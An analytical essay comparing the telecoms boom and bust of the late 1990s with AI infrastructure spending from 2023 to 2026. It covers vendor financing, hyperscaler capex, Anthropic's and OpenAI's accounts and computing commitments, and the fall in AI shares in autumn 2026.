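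Suppose a supplier makes a switch for $60 million, sells it for $100 million and lends the customer the whole price. It can report $100 million in revenue and $40 million in profit before receiving any money. If the customer goes bankrupt and the supplier recovers $14 million, it has lost $46 million and any future orders from that customer. A recovery that low was quite possible. The equipment maker Nortel extended $150 million in credit to NETtel Communications, and after NETtel went bankrupt, the highest bid for all its assets was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

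Lucent, the largest telecoms equipment maker, committed $5.7 billion in credit to customers in 2000. InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel* gives a total of $8.1 billion. Antoniewicz estimated that customers had borrowed only about $2 billion of the credit Lucent had promised. One customer, Winstar, owed Lucent about $700 million when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Winstar blamed Lucent for withholding further credit, and a court later awarded it $244 million, CFO magazine reported. Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, had lent $103 million to Convergent Communications, which went bankrupt the same month, according to Treasury & Risk (2001).

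These loans made the bust worse but were too small to explain it. Tunguz, an investor, calculates that Lucent's annual revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002. The drop was more than three times all the credit Lucent offered. Part of it came from Lucent splitting off businesses, and much of the rest came from carriers that stopped buying equipment.

Onwurah sees the same circular financing in AI, citing Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and sells it cloud services. But Microsoft received a stake in OpenAI, whereas Lucent made loans. OpenAI can't default on a stake, although Microsoft could still lose both its investment and a large customer.

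Onwurah's essay is most useful for showing how the end of a boom looks from inside a company. The first clear sign at hers came when American Express suspended the company's credit cards, some months before the company filed for bankruptcy. A lender's doubt that it would be repaid was enough to cause this, even if the company's technology worked. The essay is weaker as a forecast, because it describes only one company, which Onwurah doesn't name, and gives no source for its claim that AI infrastructure will need more than $2.5 trillion in annual revenue by 2030.

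### How far the industry fell and how long it took to recover

US telecoms employment rose 36% from January 1996 to March 2001 and then fell, according to *Cutting the cord* (Carbone, 2006). Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, laid off 12,000 workers. Lucent came close to bankruptcy between 2001 and 2003 and never regained its position, according to *The rise and demise of Lucent Technologies* (Lazonick and March, 2010).

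Noam (2006) estimates that telecoms companies worldwide accumulated more than $1 trillion of debt and lost $4 trillion in share value. Their capital investment fell by half. A fall of that size in AI investment would meet the 50% threshold for an AI winter.

| Measure | Fall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq index | 78% | Regained its March 2000 high in 2015 |
| Cisco's shares | Almost 90% | Regained their March 2000 high in December 2025 |
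| Nortel's and Lucent's shares | About 99% | Never |
| Lucent's staff | From 153,000 in 1999 to 29,800 in 2006 | Never; Lucent merged with Alcatel in December 2006 |
| Telecoms capital investment | About half | The industry stabilised in 2004 |
| Internet traffic | None | It kept almost doubling each year |

The 25 years that Cisco's shares took to regain their peak are a poor measure of how long the industry's slump lasted. Spending in the industry settled after about four years, and Cisco's sales had passed their 2001 level by 2005. The shares took much longer because investors in March 2000 had priced in growth that no company of Cisco's size could sustain. American consumer prices nearly doubled over those 25 years, so at the end of 2025 a share was worth only about half its old peak in real terms, excluding dividends.

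The losses also fell very unevenly. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* notes that total revenue from telecoms services kept rising through the bust. Mobile telephony was booming, and even Global Crossing's legitimate data revenue was growing. The crash was among suppliers, whose customers had already bought years' worth of equipment. If AI followed the same pattern, chip makers could lose most of their orders while people used AI more than ever.

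### Whether the bust left something useful behind

Internet users gained a great deal from the carriers' losses. Bankruptcy let the carriers write off debts and keep their networks running, so they could charge less than a company that still had to pay for its cables. YouTube started in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, when sending video had become cheap. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes a similar possible outcome for AI, in which businesses that use it prosper while competition keeps its suppliers from earning back their investment.

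The internet companies that survived also had less competition. Few people could have identified them at the time. In April 2001 some analysts questioned how long Amazon could keep paying interest on its $2.1 billion of debt while it was losing money. PSINet, from the same sample of 35 companies, had $3.6 billion of debt and $520 million in cash, and went bankrupt.

The fibre laid during the boom only partly supports the common argument that bubbles are worth the losses because they pay for infrastructure that society needs later. Much of it went unused for many years, and an article in Communications of the ACM describes companies laying new fibre while miles of cable from the 1990s still carried nothing. Companies had also built far more capacity between cities than was needed, and far too little in the last stretch to people's homes. In 2002 Odlyzko calculated that carrying all American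 internet traffic over long distances would cost about $2 billion a year at the new low prices, out of a market of about $15 billion for business connections. Cheaper long-distance capacity could therefore no longer save customers much, and they still needed better local lines.

AI chips are much less likely than fibre to still be useful if demand takes years to catch up with capacity. If capacity has grown 500-fold and demand fourfold, demand has to grow another 125-fold to catch up, which takes about seven doublings, or seven years at one doubling a year. Fibre still works after seven years in the ground, but an AI chip that is worth running for five years would be scrap by then, because newer chips would do the same work with less electricity.

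The difference between networks and data centres is smaller than this suggests. The lasers and routers at the ends of a fibre also went out of date, and a data centre has long-lived parts, such as its building and power connection. A bust in AI would also leave behind trained models and people who know how to build them. But chips are a large part of the cost of an AI data centre, so a much larger share of the spending would have gone on things that soon lose their value than in the telecoms boom.

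Short-lived chips might also shorten a bust. If they last five years, about a fifth of the stock wears out or becomes uneconomic each year, so a glut would shrink even if demand did not grow. Orders might then return sooner for chip makers than they did for Lucent and Corning. But AI developers would have less old capacity to rely on in the meantime, and a long fall in spending would reduce their computing power more than the telecoms bust reduced the carriers' network capacity.

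### Railways and Perez's account of boom and crash

Railway builders had made the same mistakes in the nineteenth century. In Britain in the 1840s, promoters hired "traffic takers" to estimate how much business a new line would bring. According to an account Odlyzko quotes, one of them counted the sheep at a Wiltshire fair and assumed the same number would travel every day of the year. He then doubled or trebled the result to allow for development, and concluded that the sheep alone would earn investors 15%.

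American railways had the same debt problem. They borrowed heavily to lay new lines until they were offering more bonds than investors wanted. Many went bankrupt, a large bank failed with them, and the financial panic of 1873 followed. These cases show that lenders can stop a boom even when the technology is sound. But railways are a doubtful guide to what AI spending would leave behind, because track and tunnels last even longer than fibre. The canals of the early nineteenth century might be a closer parallel, since many lost their purpose when railways arrived.

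The economist Carlota Perez built a general theory from such episodes in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including railways, mass production and computing. In each, speculators first fund new infrastructure and companies, usually faster than customers can use them. A crash follows, after which governments and businesses change their rules and habits, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. During this long period, which she calls deployment, profits come from using the technology rather than from rising share prices.

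If AI follows this order, a crash would come before its widest use and wouldn't prove that the technology had failed. Hospitals, courts and insurers would adapt mostly during deployment, after the crash, so the money could run out before AI does much high-stakes work. In Perez's account, a crash also gives governments a reason to write new rules, which might end the delay.

The theory is much less help with timing. It rests on five cases, which Perez chose and dated with hindsight, and her list leaves out technologies that attracted a bubble but never became important. She later treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of a single turning point, so even someone who accepted her account could not have known in 2002 whether the worst was over. The theory also doesn't settle whether AI is a new revolution, with its crash still ahead, or a late stage of the computing revolution, whose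 crash has already happened.

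## Spending, revenue and debt in the AI boom of 2023 to 2026

The largest cloud companies spent about five times as much on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets in 2026 as in 2023. Like the telecoms carriers of the 1990s, they are building before they know how much customers will pay. Investors can see more of the finances this time because Anthropic, an AI developer, had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in late 2026.

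### Spending by year

The totals below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The 2026 total must include an estimate for the end of the year, and the totals from 2027 onward are financial analysts' consensus forecasts.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | 3% lower |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 56% higher |
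| 2025 | $416 billion | 73% higher |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 87% higher |
| 2027 (forecast) | About $1.1 trillion | About 42% higher |
| 2028 to 2030 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year | Roughly level |

Capex is only a rough measure of AI spending. It includes things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out electricity, researchers' pay and much of the computing capacity that companies rent.

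The research company TrendForce estimates the combined capex of nine companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In May, its *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026) put the 2026 total at about $830 billion. By October the estimate had risen to $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce also raised its 2027 forecast from about $1.3 trillion in August to more than $1.5 trillion in October.

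In December TrendForce lowered its 2027 forecast to about $1.46 trillion, according to udn's *研調：美國晶片管制、資料中心建置變數 AI 供應鏈成長動能承壓*, a Taiwanese news report. That is still about 55% more than in 2026, and more than TrendForce expected in August. It expects nearly $1.67 trillion in 2028, a rise of only about 14%.

TrendForce gave several reasons for the cut, including tighter American controls on chip exports. It lowered its forecast most for Oracle, which relies heavily on borrowing and selling shares. Microsoft plans to rent more of its computing capacity from other companies, which moves the cost from capex to operating expenses. Those companies still have to buy the chips, so a fall in the hyperscalers' capex would not by itself prove that an AI winter had begun.

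### Cash flow, debt and leases

On 30 November 2026 the credit-rating agency Moody's compared this spending with the cash available to pay for it at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and the much smaller CoreWeave. The six companies would spend about $800 billion in 2026, according to Key4biz's Italian report *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* (2026). In the year to June they had generated $644 billion of cash after paying dividends.

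The two figures cover different periods, so the gap of about $156 billion is only a rough estimate of how much the companies have to borrow or take from savings. Moody's expects their capex to pass $1 trillion in 2027. If it does, the gap will widen unless their cash flow grows by about as much as their capex.

The five hyperscalers, excluding CoreWeave, had about $770 billion of adjusted debt in mid-2026. They had also committed to $2.8 trillion of further spending, most of which Moody's doesn't count as debt. udn's *科技巨擘AI支出明年衝破1兆美元！穆迪示警貸款機構風險升高* gives the same figures and adds that $1 trillion of the commitments is for data-centre leases that have not yet started. A company that leases a data centre still under construction may pay nothing until the building is ready, but it will then usually owe rent even if it no longer needs the space.

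The $2.8 trillion is more than four years of the companies' cash flow at the current rate. But the payments are spread over many years, and Moody's thinks most hyperscalers can take on more debt. It also expects demand for AI computing to stay strong in 2027. Its warning is mainly for the banks and credit funds that finance data centres, and for smaller cloud companies and AI developers that depend on outside money.

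CoreWeave, one of those smaller companies, expects revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026 and had about $47 billion of debt at the end of September, according to the German share-news article *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). Interest at 10% on all of that debt would take more than a third of its 2026 revenue. TrendForce expects CoreWeave to keep its capex about level in 2027, because customers have paid in advance or signed contracts. Smaller neoclouds that have not yet raised the money may have to cut their capex.

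### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most reliable figures for any company that mainly develops AI models. The yearly figures in this table are audited and come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The figures for 2026 come from an amended filing that Sacra's *Anthropic* summarises.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
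|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.55 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $42.0 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | $1.26 billion | $104.0 billion |

The huge net losses are misleading. Anthropic has borrowed money through convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. This and similar changes made up $94.3 billion of the net loss in 2026 without costing the company any cash. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over those nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

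Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026 and then lost $567 million in the third. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) attributes the loss to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and to $5 billion of computing capacity, bought at short notice and high prices because customers wanted more than Anthropic had reserved. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The company spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year.

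Whether Anthropic's business is profitable depends partly on how one counts research spending. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That left 85 cents of every dollar of revenue. It spent another $6.6 billion on computing, mostly for training models, research and internal use, which left 45 cents. Anthropic could save a great deal by no longer developing new models, but customers would probably leave for a rival with a better one. Research is therefore a regular cost of keeping the revenue, at least while competition remains this strong.

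Anthropic's revenue growth is also slowing, from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. At a steady 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow about 4.7-fold in a year. But Anthropic has to buy computing capacity long before it knows how much it will sell. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that it could go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of the tenfold it had planned for, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). The latest quarterly rate, if sustained, would bring growth close to fivefold. Anthropic has since raised much more money, so it could now survive such a shortfall for longer.

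### OpenAI's run rate

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so information about its finances comes from investors and news reports. In late September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that its annualised revenue was close to $70 billion. In October, Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) put the figure for the same month at almost $50 billion.

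Most of the difference comes from what counts as revenue. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon keeps about $16. Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the $16 as an expense. OpenAI normally leaves out sales through cloud partners. The higher figure was meant to make the two companies comparable. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), that figure counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships.

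Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the higher figure to investors, but according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), investors calculated it by adding 70% growth to a figure of $40 billion for August, which gives $68 billion. Either way, $50 billion is the better figure to compare with OpenAI's later results.

OpenAI's run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, almost 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The target must have been a little over $60 billion. OpenAI's revenue therefore stopped growing for about two months, but it didn't fall by $20 billion. The Journal's unnamed sources blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, though Reuters said it could not immediately verify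 the account (*OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*). Two months is also a short time, and OpenAI says its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter.

OpenAI's actual revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter and about $10 billion in the third. On the same basis, Anthropic would still be ahead, with about $14 billion in the third quarter. This estimate takes a sixth off its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, because the fees it paid to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, about a sixth of its revenue.

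OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic, according to the Journal. The Economist's *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI expected to use up $17 billion of cash in 2026, after $9 billion in 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI forecast sales of $100 billion by 2028 and $200 billion by 2030 (Jacobs, *OpenAI projects sales of $100 billion by 2028*). It could still reach the 2028 target after a slow autumn. Its more immediate difficulty is the amount of computing capacity it has agreed to buy.

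### Promises to buy computing capacity

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Funds at the end of September | About $132 billion | More than $130 billion |
| Computing commitments in total | About $895 billion | About $750 billion |
| Part due by the end of 2030 | $447.5 billion | About $750 billion |

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that substantially all of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026. The rest due before 2031 averages about $116 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion annualized. OpenAI's commitments average roughly $185 billion a year until the end of the decade, compared with its annual revenue run rate of $50 billion.

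To cover these payments, Anthropic's revenue would therefore have to grow by about 70% and OpenAI's almost fourfold, not counting what either company pays its staff. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 70% between the first and second quarters. OpenAI's could also grow enough, but the company has much less room for a bad year. Both can also use investors' money to make the payments for a while. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its public offering would cover a little more than the first year of its payments.

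Anthropic could cancel some of these deals. After early 2027 it can leave its contract with SpaceX's AI business, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. But in September, when the deals totalled $518 billion, about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable even if Anthropic didn't use the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026).

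Together the two developers have promised to spend about $1.65 trillion. Anthropic expects to spend another $145 billion to $170 billion on chips from AMD, Google and other providers, under deals without fixed amounts. That brings the total to about $1.8 trillion, fairly close to Steve Eisman's estimate of $2 trillion.

### How money circulates between Amazon and Anthropic

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer who then buys its products. Amazon's relationship with Anthropic works in four steps:

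1. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $15 billion, subject to conditions.
2. Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion for cloud services between May 2026 and April 2036.
3. Amazon builds data centres and supplies chips, including its own Trainium chips, to provide those services.
4. Amazon sells Claude to its cloud customers, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, which can use it to pay Amazon.

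Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calls Anthropic's ties with Amazon and Google "increasingly circular". Some of the revenue Amazon's cloud business reports may be money Amazon invested in Anthropic, which would make demand look stronger than it is.

This effect is limited, because even if Anthropic spent all $33 billion of Amazon's possible investment on Amazon's services, it would cover only 30% of the $110 billion. The other $77 billion has to come from customers or from other investors. A hospital or software company that pays for Claude through Amazon brings in new money, so step 4 is much less worrying than steps 1 and 2.

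The proportion was higher in a November 2025 deal. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). The investments could have paid for up to half of the purchases.

If Anthropic failed, Amazon would have to write off its investment and find someone else to use the data centres. Amazon's other businesses are profitable, so it could afford the loss much more easily than Lucent could afford its loans to telecoms carriers.

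Broadcom, which supplies chips designed by Google, has taken on a risk closer to Lucent's. A company set up to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic borrowed $35 billion, and Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. In October 2026 Broadcom announced another such deal, worth $63 billion. Anthropic is not the borrower, so these debts are not among its loans, although its commitments include the rent. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom might have to repay the lenders for chips it had already counted as sold.

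### The revenue needed to break even

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much revenue AI data centres need. Suppose that companies spend $800 billion in a year, 60% on chips that last 5 years and 40% on buildings that last 20, and want to recover the cost and earn 10% a year on the money. The split, lifetimes and return are illustrative.

Chips: $480 billion / 5 = $96 billion a year

Buildings: $320 billion / 20 = $16 billion a year

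Return: 10% × $800 billion = $80 billion a year

The total is $192 billion a year, excluding power and staff. If the chips last only three years, they cost $160 billion a year and the total rises to $256 billion.

These figures are slightly too high because they include a 10% charge on the full $800 billion every year, although part of the money comes back each year. With equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, the companies would need about $164 billion a year if the chips last five years and $231 billion if they last three, which is still a difference of more than $60 billion a year.

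This covers only one year's spending. The simple version of the calculation requires 24 cents of revenue a year for each dollar spent. Hyperscalers' capex from 2023 to 2026 comes to about $1.59 trillion. If all of it were for AI, it would require about $380 billion of revenue a year. Adding the spending analysts expect up to 2030, and removing chips more than five years old, raises the requirement to about $1.3 trillion a year by the end of the decade.

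Published estimates are higher, partly because they include more costs. Bain estimates that $500 billion of new data centres a year would take $2 trillion of annual revenue, or four dollars of revenue for each dollar of capex. That leaves three dollars for electricity, staff, research and profit. At the same ratio, the $1.2 trillion of capex that analysts expect in 2030 would require $4.8 trillion of annual revenue.

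Applying Bain's ratio to spending of $625 billion a year would also give Chi Onwurah's unsourced figure for 2030, $2.5 trillion a year, but that may be a coincidence. Her figure is about twice the $1.3 trillion above, which would be reasonable if power, staff, research and profit together equalled the cost of the data centres. The published estimates and the simple sum all imply that revenue has to grow many times over, but they differ too much to give a precise target.

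PitchBook (2026) estimates how much Anthropic must earn to justify what investors paid for it. At a valuation of $965 billion, it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times its pace in the third quarter of 2026. Investors who bought at a higher valuation need more. Anthropic could earn enough to pay for all its data centres but still too little to justify what investors paid.

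Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. This can't be compared directly with the $380 billion, because data centre owners receive only what developers pay them. Anthropic's computing bill that quarter was about $40 billion at an annual rate. But the owners also rent chips to thousands of other customers and use them in their own products, such as search and advertising. The hyperscalers don't report that income in a way that lets anyone total it, so it is hard to establish whether AI is paying for itself.

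### Can the spending last?

Much of the demand for new data centres comes from two developers that may not be able to pay what they have promised. This supports the view that the boom is unsustainable, as does the gap between revenue and costs. Microsoft had about $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the September quarter, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel*. If that is right, Microsoft received about as much from OpenAI as OpenAI earned from all its customers, and OpenAI would need investors to pay for everything else, including its staff and its other suppliers.

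Investors have become a little less willing to fund OpenAI on the terms it wants. The company had wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but in December it was trying to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. That is still a very large amount for a company whose revenue had just stopped growing.

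The first reply is that the companies doing most of the spending are very profitable. Microsoft or Alphabet could write off a year's investment in AI and survive, which many telecoms carriers could not have done. This makes a wave of bankruptcies among the largest spenders unlikely. They could still cut spending if they decided that the next data centre wasn't worth building. The reply is weakest for Oracle, which depends more on borrowing.

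Customers also appear to want all the computing capacity they can get. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's chief executive describes the company as largely sold out through 2027. Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and raised prices by 20% when customers renewed contracts. In 2002, by contrast, carriers were using only a small part of their fibre, and prices had collapsed.

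Prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose by 30% to 50% in a single quarter, according to Thoelcke. This supports the assumption that chips can earn money for five years. But a shortage raises the price of old chips as well as new ones, and these chips could quickly become uneconomic in a glut.

A sold-out data centre is also at risk if its customers can't pay. Oracle had $664 billion of contracted future revenue in September, and its contract with OpenAI is worth about $300 billion, or 45% of that. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would have to find new customers for a lot of capacity at once. Moody's expects shortages of chips and electricity to continue in 2027, which would make new customers easier to find.

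Anthropic's growth is better evidence of demand, because most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. By September 2026 it had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Few companies would increase their spending that much if their staff found the product useless.

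Some of Anthropic's revenue is less secure. Its five largest customers account for about a quarter of the total. Anthropic estimates that another 5% to 7% came from customers who were breaking its rules, and it would lose that money if it enforced the rules.

Finally, AI is getting cheaper to use. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through lower prices and greater efficiency, without reducing its profit margins. Companies can now use AI for work that was previously not worth the cost, but Anthropic earns less on each task, so customers have to run about 67% more tasks to bring revenue back to its old level. Price cuts reduced Anthropic's revenue by roughly $600 million between the second and third quarters, but growth in use more than made up for it.

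Falling costs therefore help the companies that use AI more reliably than the companies that sell it. Developers would also benefit if they could keep some of the savings, but Bloomberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have cut prices on some models while competition from China is increasing.

### Revenue from coding, office work and chat

Nearly all of this growth has come without AI doing high-stakes work autonomously. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of its revenue came from customers who paid by usage and 21% from subscriptions.

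An agent can use far more computing on one programming task than a chatbot uses to answer a question, so a customer can spend much more without hiring more programmers. Mistakes in code are also relatively easy to catch and undo.

OpenAI earns more from the general public. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, but a survey cited by Jacobs in 2025 found that only about 3% of consumers paid for AI services. OpenAI has started showing advertisements in ChatGPT, and they have reached a run rate of $3 billion. Advertising can bring in money from people who wouldn't pay for a subscription, and a badly chosen advertisement does little harm.

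OpenAI and Anthropic do not report how much of their revenue comes from high-stakes work. Some of it must, since banks and hospitals buy software and ask chatbots for advice. But systems that do such work on their own have earned very little so far. Waymo's rides bring in about $400 million a year, compared with $108 billion for the two companies together.

This is strong evidence against William Eden's claim that AI can't earn much until it is far more reliable, but it doesn't show whether lower-stakes work can bring in ten times as much. Ege Erdil valued all the work that people can do remotely at about $20 trillion a year worldwide, so $1.3 trillion would be about 6.5% of it. AI companies might earn that much by helping people with ordinary office work. But remote work also includes law, finance and medicine, and the more of that work AI companies need to take on, the more their revenue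 depends on systems that people can trust with serious decisions.

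## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Shares in many companies that build and supply AI data centres fell between October and December 2026, some by more than half.

### From the record of 6 October to the sell-off of 4 December

The Nasdaq closed at a record 27,599.79 on 6 October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026), and Nvidia's market value was close to $6 trillion. CoreWeave's shares had already peaked in May, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, in June.

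In the midterm elections on 3 November, the Democrats won back both houses of Congress, and voters backed candidates and ballot measures that would limit new data centres. The next day Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building data centres in the United States was "going to be harder" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5% to 24,315. Stanciuc (2026) estimates in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the same exchange, lost about $2.3 trillion of market value that day. Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD fell 17.3%.

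Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after reports about his private life raised questions about national security. On 17 November the board refused to take him back, but it reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump lobbied for his return, according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 27% between 29 October and 16 November. On the day Huang returned, they rose 31.5% and the Nasdaq rose more than 6%, according to CNA's *Jensen Huang’s stunning return as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

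Anthropic went public while AI shares were falling. It priced its shares at $83, above the range it had expected (Katz, 2026, *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*). They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which valued the company at about $2 trillion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Six days later they traded as low as $73.85, 11% below the offer price and a third below the opening price.

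Many other AI shares reached new lows on 25 November. CNA (2026) reported that Alphabet was about 35% below its mid-year level, Broadcom 41% below its high for the year, and the chip index more than 43% below its June record. The Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its October record, the usual threshold for a bear market.

Shares then recovered some of their losses, and by 3 December the Nasdaq was back at 24,773. That evening the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. The next day the Nasdaq fell 2.4% to 24,187, CoreWeave fell 12.2% and Nvidia fell 7.8%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026). Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

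The Nasdaq was then 12.4% below its record and almost exactly at its 5 November close. But Anthropic's shares rose about 4% on 4 December. Earlier that day they had briefly reached their highest level since the company's debut, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

### Why neoclouds fell furthest

A neocloud usually has to borrow before it can build. CoreWeave spent $23.6 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026, while its operations brought in $5.6 billion of cash, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026), so it had to find the other $18 billion elsewhere. In the third quarter, its net interest expense was $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million.

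CoreWeave also has little room for losses. At the end of September it had $87.4 billion of liabilities and only $4 billion of shareholders' equity. If its assets were worth 5% less than their reported value, they would no longer cover its liabilities.

CoreWeave also depends on a few customers. Microsoft provided about 67% of its revenue in 2025, according to the German article *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026), and CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI are worth about $22 billion. Bad news about OpenAI therefore affects CoreWeave more than it affects Amazon or Alphabet, which have many other customers.

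Lenders had been much less worried a few months earlier. In June the data-centre company Applied Digital sold bonds at 7% to pay for a site for CoreWeave, compared with 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). By mid-October one of CoreWeave's own bonds yielded 15%, while the average for companies with weak credit ratings was 8.41% (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*).

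CoreWeave's shares fell 48% between 13 October and 20 November, which left them 70% below their May high. They had therefore already fallen about 42% from that high by 13 October, so shareholders, like bond traders, had been worried for months. Protos argues instead that bond traders saw the company's trouble a month before shareholders did, citing the fall after 13 October.

### What an 18% yield means for CoreWeave

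The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18% on 25 November. CoreWeave pays $9.75 a year in interest for every $100 it borrowed, whatever the bonds' price. An investor who buys $100 of the bonds for about $74 gets that interest and, if CoreWeave repays in full, a profit of about $26 in 2031, which together amount to a return of about 18% a year.

The yield shows roughly what new borrowing of the same kind would cost. A new $1 billion bond at 18% would cost CoreWeave $180 million a year in interest, compared with $97.5 million at 9.75%. At 18%, interest on its $41.6 billion of debt with a claim on the whole company would be about $7.5 billion a year, more than half its expected revenue for 2026. CoreWeave doesn't have to replace all that debt at once, but it can't fund much growth by borrowing at that rate.

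CoreWeave can still borrow more cheaply if it offers lenders better security than its own promise to repay. In early December it arranged a six-year loan of $4.35 billion at about 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to the German article *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. The loan is secured by the chips that serve CoreWeave's contract with Meta, so the lenders rely mainly on Meta continuing to pay. They offered more than twice the amount CoreWeave wanted.

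Loans like this let CoreWeave build for customers with strong finances. They also give the new lenders first claim on some of its best assets, which could leave less for the bondholders if CoreWeave failed. Such a loan would be much harder to get for a data centre whose customer was OpenAI.

Yields on 1 December show how differently investors treated the borrowers. A companion article, also called *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, quotes these figures from one market-data provider.

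| Bond | Price per $100 of debt | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, due 2031 | $78.98 | 16.17% |
| Oracle, due 2035 | $78.89 | 8.67% |
| Broadcom, due 2035 | $91.88 | 6.44% |
| Nvidia, due 2031 | $95.59 | 5.61% |
| Amazon, due 2031 | $95.37 | 5.47% |

Amazon could therefore still borrow at roughly a third of CoreWeave's rate. Oracle's rate was in between, which fits its heavy reliance on debt and on OpenAI.

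### What the price of default insurance signals

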